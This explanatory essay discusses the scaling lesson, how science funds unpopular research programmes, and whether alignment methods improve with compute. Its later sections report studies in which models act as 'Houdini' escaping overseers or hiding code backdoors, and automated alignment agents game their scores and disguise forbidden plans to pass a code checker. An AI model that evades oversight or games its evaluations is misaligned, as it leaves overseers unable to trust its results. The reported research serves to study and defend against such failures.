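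Sutskever complained that models did very well on hard tests but failed at simple things. He told Patel that a model asked to fix a bug might introduce a second one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second. He compared the models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, but will probably have a worse career than a student who did well after only 100. He suspects that companies design some of their training with the tests in mind. If so, test scores overstate how well the models will do at other work. But examples of particular failures go out of date quickly, because companies keep releasing better models.

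Sutton's claim that language models don't learn from experience also needs a qualification, because a model can adapt within a task even though its weights stay fixed. Patel observed that a model working on a mathematics problem may abandon a wrong approach and try another, and GPT-3 could already pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Sutton wants the weights to change as well, so that a system can keep forming new concepts after its release.

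Strong results so far are also compatible with Sutton's forecast, since he expected language models to have "a good run" first. Suppose, changing the earlier made-up example, that a language model scores 20 + 4·log₂(*C*) until it reaches 80, where it runs out of useful text. A system that learns from experience scores only 4·log₂(*C*), but has no ceiling. The language model leads by 20 points for the first fifteen doublings of compute and then stops improving. The other system catches up after twenty doublings, which would take ten years if compute doubled every six months. For the first seven and a half of those years, researchers could not tell from the results that Sutton was right, even if they compared the two methods at several scales.

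That makes his forecast hard to refute, which is also a weakness. But Sutton's claim that learning from experience should be much more scalable than learning from text is easier to check. If the scores of systems that learn from experience rise faster with compute, Oak Lab could show the steeper slope in small experiments, as Gundlach and colleagues did for the Transformer, long before its systems could compete with the best language models.

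## Whether one vindicated minority justifies funding others

Many groups in every science think, as Oak Lab does, that their field has taken a wrong turn. Most have no quick experiment that would show whether they are right. According to the heterodoxy lesson, funders should support some of them anyway. But people tell the story of neural networks only because it ended well, so it can't show how often such support succeeds.

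### Forgotten failures

Survivorship bias is the error of judging a strategy by its successes alone because people have forgotten its failures. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) opens with a story that invites this error. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two and told him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, which they thought had almost no chance of working. He put nearly all his effort into the third, succeeded within four years and shared a Nobel Prize in 2007. Capecchi has said that if he had failed to get good data in time, his funding would have ended and nobody would be discussing the technique. Papers about creativity rarely mention scientists who ignored their reviewers and were wrong.

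Some researchers who turned out to be wrong persisted for as long as the neural network researchers did. In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature. Most physicists lost interest within months, when other laboratories couldn't repeat the result, but a small community was still holding conferences on cold fusion thirty years later. Google paid about thirty researchers to look again, and in 2019 they reported in *Nature* that they had found no evidence of it. The virologist Peter Duesberg argued from 1987 onwards that HIV does not cause AIDS. The South African government took his claim seriously enough to delay treatment, so a mistaken minority can do much more harm than wasting its grants.

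Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, discusses two scientific minorities. By the 1790s, only Joseph Priestley and a handful of other chemists still defended the mistaken theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. In the 1920s and 1930s, Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists correctly defended Alfred Wegener's theory that continents move, although geophysicists seemed to have proved that no available force could move them. Kitcher thinks Priestley and du Toit each made their field better off, but du Toit's colleagues had no obvious way to tell whether he would turn out to be right.

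A funder would like to know what fraction of minority research programmes are eventually vindicated. Nobody has a reliable figure, partly because nobody keeps a register of unpopular programmes and historians seldom write about the abandoned ones. The count also depends on when it is made. A historian would have listed continental drift as a failure in 1950 and connectionism as one in 1975. It depends, too, on what qualifies as a single programme. Neural networks succeeded if they are counted as one programme, but most kinds of network failed if each is counted separately. Even a single case can be hard to classify. Wegener was right that continents move but wrong about what moves them, so he could be counted as a success or a failure.

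Looking only at great discoveries would not show how often unpopular views are right, even if every discovery had begun as one. If ten unpopular views led to great discoveries and another 990 were wrong, 99 per cent of unpopular views would have been wrong.

### A hundred unpopular programmes

A funder with no base rate can still work out how good the odds would need to be. Suppose that a hundred unpopular programmes each cost 1 unit a year for 20 years, or 2,000 units in all, and that one of them succeeds. The success brings a breakthrough forward by some number of years. The funding pays for itself if

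value of having the breakthrough one year earlier > total cost ÷ (number of successes × years gained)

A year must be worth more than 667 units if the breakthrough comes three years earlier, and more than 4,000 if it comes only six months earlier.

| Assumption | Total cost | Total years gained | A year must be worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| One success in 100, three years gained | 2,000 | 3 | 667 |
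| One success in 100, six months gained | 2,000 | 0.5 | 4,000 |
| One success in 100, ten years gained | 2,000 | 10 | 200 |
| Five successes in 100, three years gained by each | 2,000 | 15 | 133 |
| One success in 1,000, three years gained | 20,000 | 3 | 6,667 |
| One success in 100 after 40 years, three years gained | 4,000 | 3 | 1,333 |

Every input changes the answer in proportion, so most of the uncertainty comes from the inputs the funder knows least about. A funder can usually predict the cost of a small programme to within a factor of two. The estimated success rate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and so could the number of years gained, since other people might have made the same discovery soon afterwards. Together, these two errors can move the threshold by a factor of a hundred.

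Delay also raises the threshold, because the funder pays first and benefits later. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, the threshold in the first row rises from 667 to about 1,210.

If the funder drops 80 of the programmes after five years and keeps 20 for the full term, the cost falls from 2,000 units to 800, but the funder may drop the one that would have succeeded. The saving is worth the risk only if the chance of keeping that programme is above 40 per cent, and choosing at random would give 20 per cent. So the funder needs some ability to recognise promise after five years, though not a great deal, and connectionism might well have failed such a test.

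Nintil, a blog about how science works, discusses a 2015 mathematical model in which the best way to get breakthroughs is to start many projects and end the unpromising ones early. The blog objects that researchers choose what to propose. If they expect their funding to be cut after a few years, they won't propose slow projects, so the funder will never get to consider them.

Neural networks look like a good investment on these terms. Funding a hundred programmes at CIFAR's roughly $1 million a year would cost $2 billion over 20 years. If the only success brought deep learning forward by one year, the low end of the earlier guess for Hinton's group, the funding would be worthwhile as long as that year was worth more than $2 billion. Given the size of the AI industry, it probably was. (Someone who thinks AI is arriving too fast would count the extra year as a harm.) But few neglected ideas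 have ever proved as valuable as deep learning, so using it to value the average success would be survivorship bias again, this time about the value of a success instead of its probability.

### When a field should split its effort

The arithmetic so far covers only money, but unpopular programmes also need people, most of whom could have worked on the favoured approach instead. Kitcher asked when a field does better by moving some researchers to the less promising approach, even if everyone agrees which one that is.

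His example is a community of chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. There are two methods, and every chemist knows that the first is more likely to work. If each chemist simply picks the better method, all of them pick the same one, and they are stuck if it fails. Kitcher supposes that a method with *n* people working on it succeeds with probability

*p*(1 − e^(−*kn*))

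Here *p* is the method's chance of success with unlimited staff, and *k* measures how quickly extra people help. The first few people add the most. To keep the algebra simple, he also assumes that at most one method can work. If *N* chemists are available, the number who should use the better method is

*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*

or all *N* of them if the formula gives a larger number. The table applies this to 100 chemists, with *k* = 0.05 and a better method whose *p*₁ is 60 per cent. If all of them used it, they would succeed 59.6 per cent of the time.

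| Weaker method's chance with unlimited staff | People who should work on it | Chance that the field succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 43 | 83.0% |
| 5% | 25 | 62.2% |
| 1% | 9 | 59.7% |
| 0.3% | 0 | 59.6% |

The case for splitting is very strong when the second method is a serious rival. If it has a 5 per cent chance, a reasonable estimate for neural networks in 2005, a quarter of the field should still work on it, though the gain is under three percentage points. At 1 per cent the gain is negligible, and below about 0.4 per cent nobody should work on it. Under the formula, concentration is also better if a method needs many people to make progress. With *k* at 0.005 instead of 0.05, all 100 chemists should use the better method even if the other has a 30 per cent chance. Kitcher's model therefore supports variety among approaches that informed people take seriously, but gives no general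 reason to fund ideas they consider nearly hopeless.

Kitcher also argued that fields may not need a wise funder to achieve the split, because personal ambition can produce it. Suppose that whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and that everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. A crowded method then becomes less attractive, because more people are competing for the same prize. In the first row of the table, selfish chemists would stop switching methods once about 72 were using the better one and 28 the weaker one. The field would succeed 81 per cent of the time, almost as often as with the ideal split.

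The arrangement fails if a method needs a critical mass of people before it shows any promise. A chemist who switches to it alone gains nothing, so nobody switches. Kitcher proposes letting a laboratory director move a whole group at once. CIFAR did something similar when it brought scattered neural network researchers into one programme.

Michael Strevens's *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) applies this kind of reasoning to the custom of giving almost all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Strevens argues that this custom is especially good at directing researchers to the programmes where they will most benefit society. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, replies that this defence assumes that published findings are sound. A rule that rewards only the first to publish gives researchers little reason to check each other's findings, many of which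 do not hold up when somebody does. If nobody had been willing to repeat the cold fusion experiment, for example, the field could have kept dividing its effort based on a false result.

Michael Weisberg reports on his project page, *Division of Cognitive Labor*, that he and Ryan Muldoon have criticised Kitcher's and Strevens's models, mainly because the scientists in them know too much. These scientists know how many people are working on each method and how its chances of success depend on that number. The neat division of labour can disappear if they know slightly less. Kitcher had defended the assumption that scientists know how the chances depend on the numbers, calling it an idealised version of rough judgements they really make, such as that too many people are working on something.

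Another problem with using prizes to protect minority views in research is that they come late. Bengio's students in the early 2000s needed jobs within a few years, and the chance that their supervisor would win a Turing Award in 2018 would have been little comfort. A prize attracts only people who can support themselves until it is awarded, which is a reason for funders to offer secure posts as well.

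### How a field drops the better option

A field can also start with a sensible division of effort and lose it. Doctors had suspected since 1875 that bacteria might cause stomach ulcers, and this idea competed for decades with the theory that excess acid caused them. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Palmer examined stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living there, but he had used a stain that barely shows the species responsible. His study was large and careful, so most researchers believed it and worked on acid for the next 25 years. *Helicobacter pylori's Unconventional Role in Health and Disease* (Dorer, Talarico and Salama, 2009) recalls that scientists thought the acid made the stomach "a virtual Sahara desert for microbes".

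In 1979 Robin Warren used a different stain and saw the bacteria. His colleague Barry Marshall later drank a culture of them, fell ill and cured himself with antibiotics. The two won a Nobel Prize in 2005. They too were a vindicated minority, and researchers had neglected their idea because of one misleading result that nearly everyone had read.

The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this kind of mistake with computer simulations in 2007 and 2010. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains his model with the example of doctors choosing between two drugs. The doctors know that the old drug works half the time and that the new drug works with probability either 0.501 or 0.499. The true figure is 0.501. Each doctor starts with a random degree of confidence in the new drug and prescribes whichever drug she thinks is better to 1,000 patients.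 She then updates her confidence using her own results and those of the colleagues she talks to, following Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Then all the doctors choose again.

Only doctors who prescribe the new drug produce evidence about it. The new drug is better, but by so little that about 46 per cent of batches will show fewer than 500 successes and count against it. If every doctor sees every result, a run of bad batches can discourage all of them at once. They go back to the old drug, and nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. But if the doctors are arranged in a ring and each sees only her own results and those of her two neighbours, a bad batch discourages at most three of them. The rest keep prescribing the new drug, and their results may persuade the others to try it again. Zollman found that doctors in sparse networks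 took longer to agree but were more likely to agree on the better drug.

Rosenstock and colleagues reran the simulations over a much wider range of conditions, at least 10,000 times for each setting, and found that the ring's advantage was usually small or absent. With ten doctors and batches of 1,000, the advantage fell below two percentage points when the new drug's success rate was raised to 0.51, and to zero at 0.525. Enlarging the community also removed most of the advantage. With 100 doctors and the original success rates, the ring chose the better drug 100 per cent of the time and the fully connected group 99.12 per cent, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected group.

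Less communication therefore helps only when few researchers, small samples and little difference between the options make learning hard. Rosenstock and colleagues say that nobody knows which real fields meet these conditions. They also point out better remedies than limiting communication. Scientists can require more data before they reject a theory, or they can rely on stubborn or exploratory colleagues who keep testing the less popular option. These remedies prevent a hasty verdict while letting everyone see all the evidence.

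Zollman's conclusion that a field needs some diversity of opinion for a while, but that the diversity should eventually end, did hold in all the models that Rosenstock and colleagues discuss. Zollman found that either stubbornness or limited communication could provide this diversity, but that both together could keep the field divided indefinitely. A funder who protected every minority forever would have a similar problem, as the cold fusion conferences suggest.

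*Better than Best*, a modelling paper by Wu, reaches a related result for groups searching among many possible solutions. If everyone copies the best solution found so far, the group may settle too soon on a mediocre one. Groups whose members copy any solution better than their own explore for longer and can end up with a better solution. This finding also favours slower agreement, but it doesn't require anyone to defend a particular unpopular solution.

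Neural networks don't fit the drug model well. In the model, the new drug is better from the start and bad luck hides this. Neural networks were worse on most tasks until chips improved, so more evidence in the 1990s would only have confirmed the majority's opinion of them. Regular retesting of rejected methods would have helped. A version of the model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman allows for this, since its researchers sometimes try the option they think is worse. When they do so often enough, full communication works better than the ring. But real researchers can't switch methods instantly as the simulated ones can, so a field that wants to retest an old method needs to keep at least a few people who can still use it.

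### Grants that tolerate failure

*Can Scientific Communities Profit from Evaluative Diversity?* points out that philosophers have used models like these to make recommendations for real science. The models can show how variety might help, but testing whether it does requires data on actual funding. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, whose paper tells Capecchi's story, compared two ways of funding American biologists. A standard NIH grant supports a defined project, and renewal depends on results. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large charity, chooses people instead of projects. It typically appoints them for five years, reviews them leniently the first time and lets them change direction. Those who lose their appointment still get two years of reduced funding.

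The study followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. The comparison group came from 393 biologists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers and relied mainly on NIH grants. Because HHMI did not choose its scientists at random, Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to prizewinners who resembled the HHMI scientists in publications, funding and other respects. They estimated that an HHMI appointment increased the number of papers a scientist published by 39 per cent and the number among the most-cited 1 per cent by 96 per cent. HHMI scientists also published 35 per cent more flops, meaning papers with a worse citation record than anything they had written before. If HHMI had only picked more talented people, they would probably have had more hits but not more flops, so this result suggests the appointments led scientists to take more risks.

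Nintil doubts that the appointments caused all the difference. HHMI's scientists already had more than twice as many papers in the top 1 per cent before their appointment. The statistical model of HHMI's choices accounted for only 16 per cent of the variation in who was chosen, and the institute's judges could consider much that a publication record doesn't show. The paper's alternative method, which Nintil considers less vulnerable to existing trends, gives a 43 per cent increase in top papers instead of 96. Nintil adds that the contrast in grant length is out of date, since fewer than a tenth of standard NIH grants now run for three years or less.

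Even the lower figure would be a large benefit, but it applies to patient funding for people who were already successful. CIFAR made this kind of bet when it supported Hinton, who was an established professor in 2004. HHMI's results are little evidence about the different bet of funding an unknown researcher with an unpopular theory. Capecchi's case suggests a way to help such people without having to identify them. He used money meant for two respectable projects on a third that his reviewers disliked. A grant with loose conditions lets researchers back their own unpopular ideas without the funder having to judge which are good.

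An official evaluation of the NIH Director's Pioneer Award, which funds bold research, covered 35 scientists who received it between 2004 and 2006. According to Nintil's summary, experts rated the Pioneers' best papers above those of comparable scientists on standard grants. Half of the Pioneers' papers appeared in the top 1 per cent of journals, compared with 30 per cent of the other scientists' papers. But the awards were expensive, and the same money spent on randomly chosen standard grants would have produced about twice as many papers and usually more citations in total, although the Pioneers' most-cited papers did better than those from the random grants. The award's value for money therefore depends on whether a few outstanding papers matter more than many good ones.

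In an earlier evaluation, about 80 per cent of rejected applicants said they had pursued their ideas at least in part, using other grants or working without funding, and 24 per cent had pursued them in full. This affects the estimate of years gained in the hundred-programme example. If most good ideas get funded somewhere, special protection only makes them happen a little sooner or on a larger scale, so the threshold for that protection to be worthwhile is higher. But these applicants were well-regarded scientists, and people with worse reputations might have found it harder to carry on.

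### Newcomers, novelty and large fields

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), by Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin, compared the small fields of 452 eminent life scientists who had died while still active with similar fields whose eminent scientists were still alive. After a death, the dead scientist's former collaborators published less in the field. Other scientists published about 8 per cent more, drew on different earlier work and were disproportionately likely to write highly cited papers.

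An unexpected death is close to a natural experiment, so this is better evidence of cause and effect than the HHMI comparison. It suggests that a dominant group can discourage good outsiders, even unintentionally. But most of the outsiders who moved in were competent scientists with new approaches who had been working on something else, rather than dissenters who had waited for decades with a rejected theory. The result supports helping newcomers enter a field, perhaps by limiting how long the same people control its grants and journals, more than it supports paying a persistent minority to stay.

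Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan examined new approaches more directly in *Bias Against Novelty in Science* (2017). They took the research articles from 2001 indexed in the Web of Science, a large database, and looked at which journals each one cited. An article counted as novel if it cited a pair of journals that no earlier article had cited together, and as more novel if the two journals were far apart in subject. Highly novel papers varied more in their outcomes than others and were more likely to end up among the most-cited 1 per cent. But they took longer to be recognised, doing worse on citation counts over the first few years, and they tended to appear in less prestigious journals.

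A funder who judges work by its first three years will therefore undervalue new combinations of ideas. But novelty is different from unpopularity. An unfashionable 2001 paper on neural networks might have scored low on novelty because it cited the same journals as hundreds of earlier papers. The study also includes only papers that a journal accepted, so it omits novel work that failed completely.

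Jacob Foster, Andrey Rzhetsky and James Evans tried to allow for such failures in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2015). They extracted the chemicals mentioned in millions of biomedical abstracts and built a network linking those that scientists had studied together. A paper could introduce a new chemical or connection, or explore known ones further. Innovative papers were rarer and more likely to have a high impact, but the extra reward did not make up for the greater risk of having nothing to publish. Caution is therefore sensible for scientists who mainly want a steady career. Prizewinners' careers were consistent with scientists taking such risks as occasional gambles for exceptional success.

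This supports paying researchers to take more risks, because society benefits from a breakthrough, while a failure mostly hurts the researcher. It doesn't show which risks are worth taking, because a new connection between two substances looks the same in the network whether the chemist had a good or bad reason for making it.

A field's size may also affect whether new ideas catch on. Johan Chu and James Evans analysed about 90 million papers for *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (2021). In years when a field published more papers, a larger share of citations went to already well-cited papers, the list of the most-cited papers changed less, and new papers were less likely ever to join it. Chu and Evans suggest that scientists with so many papers to read rely on the well-known ones, so new ideas get too little attention to catch on.

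If the argument from citations is right, adding more people to a dominant approach can make it harder for a rival to get attention, which is a reason to reserve some money and conference time for smaller groups. But citations are an imperfect measure of progress, since a famous paper may remain among the most cited because it is right and everyone uses its method. Machine learning is also an awkward case for the argument, because the Transformer paper appeared in a large, fast-growing field in 2017 and was famous within a few years.

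None of these studies follows a set of unpopular programmes from the start and counts how many succeed, so the success rate in the hundred-programme example is still a guess. Nintil recommends that funders introduce some randomness, which could help to measure that rate. A funder could pick unpopular proposals that reviewers consider competent, draw lots for the money, and track both the winners and the losers. Comparing the two groups after 10 or 20 years would show how much the funding had achieved and how often the losers made the same discoveries anyway.

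Canada's support for neural networks is often cited as an argument for patience, but the country recently missed a chance to learn whether long grants to people produce better science. Its health research agency had been putting about $100 million of its yearly $600 million into seven-year grants that backed people instead of projects. The agency decided to end them because of concerns about how fairly it was distributing the money, and Nintil could find no analysis of whether the grants had improved the science.

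## Applying the scaling lesson to alignment

A lottery among unpopular proposals would take 10 or 20 years to produce results, and many alignment researchers doubt that they have that long. Some of them instead draw two arguments from the scaling lesson. The first is that alignment will probably advance through experiments, as deep learning did. The second is that a good safety method should work better when developers give it more compute. Both arguments assume that researchers can tell whether a method is working, which was easy in chess and image recognition but may be much harder in alignment.

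### The argument from history

In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, argued that nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiments, intuition and crude tricks, with little help from sophisticated theory. He expected alignment to progress the same way and doubted that abstract work on decision theory would solve it. He was also sceptical of the latest research by Paul Christiano, whom he called the most respected person in the field, because Christiano was by then trying to solve alignment with mathematics.

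Aschenbrenner was also dissatisfied with the experimental work of the time. The standard way to align chatbots was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people say which of a model's answers they prefer and training makes such answers more likely. He expected this to fail once models produced work that people could no longer judge, such as a design for a new AI system in hundreds of thousands of lines of code. He wanted researchers to think hard about which methods might still work at that point, then test them on existing models. He estimated that about 300 people worked on alignment, compared with perhaps 100,000 on machine learning, so he thought the lack of progress was almost no evidence that the problem was intractable.

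The history of neural networks partly supports Aschenbrenner's doubts about theory. Support vector machines had mathematical guarantees, yet deep networks, which had almost none, outperformed them. But the bitter lesson doesn't favour experiment over theory, and a theorem about what a learning algorithm does with unlimited compute would be in its spirit. Theory also did more for deep learning than Aschenbrenner acknowledged. Backpropagation is an application of calculus, and Hochreiter's mathematical analysis explained why the early layers of deep networks hardly learned.

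Experiments were productive in deep learning because they had clear results. In 2012 anyone could see that AlexNet had won the ImageNet competition, which tested what its developers wanted it to do, classify photographs correctly. The historical argument therefore applies best to the parts of alignment where an experiment can show success as clearly.

### Safety methods that improve with compute

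Jesse Hoogland's *The Sweet Lesson* (2025) turns Sutton's lesson into a rule that safety methods should be designed to scale with compute. A method that doesn't scale, such as a fixed list of forbidden phrases, may work today but fall behind as AI systems grow. Hoogland gives six examples of research intended to follow this rule. Compute can help debate, deliberative alignment and Scientist AI in different ways.

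In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge who may know much less than they do picks the winner. Suppose one debater defends a proof a million lines long that contains a single mistake. The other debater says which half the mistake is in, then which half of that half, and so on until one line is left. Twenty rounds are enough, because 2²⁰ is a little over a million, and the judge only has to check the last line. More compute allows more rounds and better debaters, so the same judge can settle harder questions. But this works only if the honest debater can find the mistake. A dishonest one might offer an argument so tangled that its opponent knows it is wrong but can't say where. Theorists are working on rules of debate that would defeat this tactic, and they also have to ask whether trained debaters would play as the theory predicts.

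In deliberative alignment, developers give a single model written safety rules and train it to reason about them before it answers. Extra compute at each use lets the model reason for longer, so it might detect, for instance, that an innocent-looking request is one step in a fraud. This helps only if the longer reasoning applies the rules. Hoogland asks whether the model has absorbed them or has learned shortcuts. If it has learned shortcuts, longer reasoning might produce more convincing justifications for breaking the rules.

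Scientist AI is a proposal by Yoshua Bengio. It would serve as a guardrail that estimates how likely an action is to cause serious harm, so that developers could block the action if the risk were too high. The estimate averages over many hypotheses about how the world works and gives more weight to those that fit the data:

P(harm | action, data) = Σ P(harm | action, *h*) × P(*h* | data)

The sum runs over every hypothesis *h*, and there are far too many to go through, so a neural network learns to sample the important ones. Bengio and his colleagues, whom Hoogland quotes, say that the method converges to the correct prediction as compute grows, so that "more computation means better and more trustworthy answers". For that to be true, the sampling must converge as intended, at least one hypothesis must be close to the truth, and "harm" in the formula must mean what people mean by it.

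Hoogland points out that if a method improves with compute, somebody has to show that the limit it approaches is safe. He adopts a division of labour suggested by Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate. Theorists work out what a method would do with enough compute and data, and experimenters check whether the theorists' assumptions hold in practice. Earlier theorists studied ideal reasoners and decision-makers. Hoogland thinks theorists can now also study the limits of the training methods that developers actually use, because it is clearer what kind of system might become generally intelligent. He would keep both kinds of theory, since growing compute could bring systems close to their limits quite suddenly. Aschenbrenner's argument left theorists little to do, but experimenters can't take over the job Hoogland gives theorists, because nobody can run an experiment with unlimited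 compute.

### Weak overseers and strong systems

Debate is a form of scalable oversight, in which people or weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. To measure how such supervision holds up as the stronger system pulls ahead, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play four games. In each game a "Guard" tries to catch or stop a "Houdini". The results of all the pairings gave each model two ratings, one for each role, on the Elo scale used in chess. A Guard rated *E*_G beats a Houdini rated *E*_H with probability

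1 / (1 + 10^((*E*_H − *E*_G)/400))

so a player with a 400-point advantage wins ten games out of eleven. For each model's general ability, Engels and colleagues used its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. They then fitted lines showing how skill in each role rises with general ability.

Instead of having a weak Guard face a much stronger Houdini directly, a trusted model could check a slightly stronger one, which would then check a stronger one still. Small steps are safer than large ones, but every step has to succeed. If each of ten steps succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the whole chain succeeds only 35 per cent of the time. The table gives the chance of success with the best number of steps for each game, when the final system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

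| Game | The overseer's task | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after hearing both debaters | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Five villagers find the one player who is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a malicious function hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is worse than it looks because a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. Success generally falls further as the gap widens.

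The slopes of the lines bear more directly on the scaling lesson. In Debate and Wargames, general ability helped the overseer and did almost nothing for the system it was overseeing. In Mafia it helped both sides, but the overseers more. In Backdoor Code it helped the attacker more. According to these lines, if both sides became stronger by the same amount, the overseer's chances would improve in Debate, Wargames and Mafia but get worse in Backdoor Code. So a safety method can follow Hoogland's rule and still fail if it doesn't improve faster than AI systems get better at defeating it.

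Engels and colleagues calculated the chances of success from the fitted lines rather than by running a chain of overseers. Their models behaved deceptively only because a prompt told them to. In Backdoor Code, more capable models wrote more backdoors that worked, but their working backdoors were no harder to spot, so the attacker's steep slope reflects programming skill more than skill at hiding backdoors.

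### Optimising a stand-in for human judgement

RLHF also relies on a weak overseer. Developers can't ask people about every answer, so they train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. They then optimise the chatbot to score well with the reward model. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, so optimising the chatbot too much should make its answers worse.

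In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a chatbot can be optimised against a reward model before its answers get worse. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to imitate its preferences. Finally, they optimised a chatbot against the smaller models and tracked its gold score.

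The simplest way to optimise is to generate *n* answers and keep the one that the imitation scores highest. The further this selection moves the chatbot from its usual answers, the larger the distance *d*, where *d*² = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. (Statisticians call *d*² the KL divergence.) The gold score *R* followed the curve

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

in which α and β depend on the reward model. The score rises at first, peaks at *d* = α/2β and then falls. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, keeping the best of 10 answers gives a gold score of 0.83, the best of 150 gives the peak of 1.00, and the best of 60,000 gives only 0.66. Someone who generated 400 times as many answers as the peak requires would end up with a worse one, although it would look better to the imitation. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after tests with up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up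 to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more training comparisons both improved gold scores. Chatbots with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak scores at almost the same distance from their original behaviour, so the larger one did not exploit the reward model's flaws much sooner. Developers often add a penalty to keep the chatbot close to its original behaviour, but in these experiments it had no benefit beyond that of stopping earlier. Extra compute improved results when used for a larger reward model, but eventually worsened them when used to optimise further against the same one.

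Four years later, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the amount of preference data limits the gain. Let *M* be the number of comparisons and *K* the optimisation effort, which is the *d*² of the earlier formula. The best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log *M*, *K*)

Harder optimisation helps until *K* reaches about log *M*, and after that only more comparisons help. Doubling the gain requires quadrupling log *M*, so a developer who started with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion. Aouad and colleagues proved the limit for a simplified mathematical model and then tested the formula on real networks. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters, in place of people, to produce up to 300,000 comparisons, and trained models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. The formula explained 97 to 99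 per cent of the variation in the results.

In the mathematical model, the limit holds for any method of using the comparisons, so extra compute can't overcome it. The model assumes that the quality of one answer reveals nothing about the quality of others, which seems too pessimistic for networks that generalise. Even so, the result supports Welling's objection to Sutton that cheaper chips don't supply missing data. Here the missing data are about what people want, and are probably harder to get than either study suggests, because people can be careless or misled, while the gold model is right by definition.

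### Automated alignment researchers

Compute can also supply research labour. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten known failures of language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules). For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received the model's scores on three to five benchmarks. It could also see what the other agents had tried.

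Chen and colleagues took precautions against spurious gains. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or look at the test questions. The overall score was a geometric mean, which multiplies the results, so a method that left any benchmark unimproved scored zero. The researchers also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

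For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison, because the researchers had no chance to revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, at about $4 an hour each and not counting the GPUs, while one researcher's eight hours cost $1,200. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

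In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of its behaviour covering all ten failures. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72. (Two of the three researchers are affiliated with Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its models can do this work.)

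The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a high score by chance. Others wrote training data that imitated a benchmark, or disguised a forbidden plan so that the program checking their code would approve it. None of the methods Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating, but they warn that an agent that pursued high scores more aggressively might tamper with the evaluation itself.

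This is good evidence that compute can speed up alignment work when people have already identified a failure and built tests for it. The agents also depended on fast feedback. A failure that appears only after an AI system has worked on its own for several days would take far longer to test. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability as a result.

### The missing score

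Researchers can check whether a chess program won or a photograph was labelled correctly, but they can't look up whether an advanced AI system will do what its developers intend in a new situation. They therefore use stand-ins for the real goal, such as benchmark scores and people's ratings. Extra compute will usually improve results on the stand-in, but progress towards the goal may stop or reverse, as it did when Gao and colleagues optimised a stand-in too hard. They noticed the reversal only because they had a gold score for comparison, which is missing in much of alignment.

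Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues apply this objection to automated research in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They worry that the research will look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, so that developers wrongly conclude that their next system is aligned. They set aside sabotage by automated researchers, and also honest failure, because developers would then know that they had no solution. They expect unnoticed errors because important parts of alignment research are vague tasks whose results are hard to judge. Adding more automated researchers could make matters worse by producing plausible work faster than anyone can check it. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to tasks that are this hard to judge.

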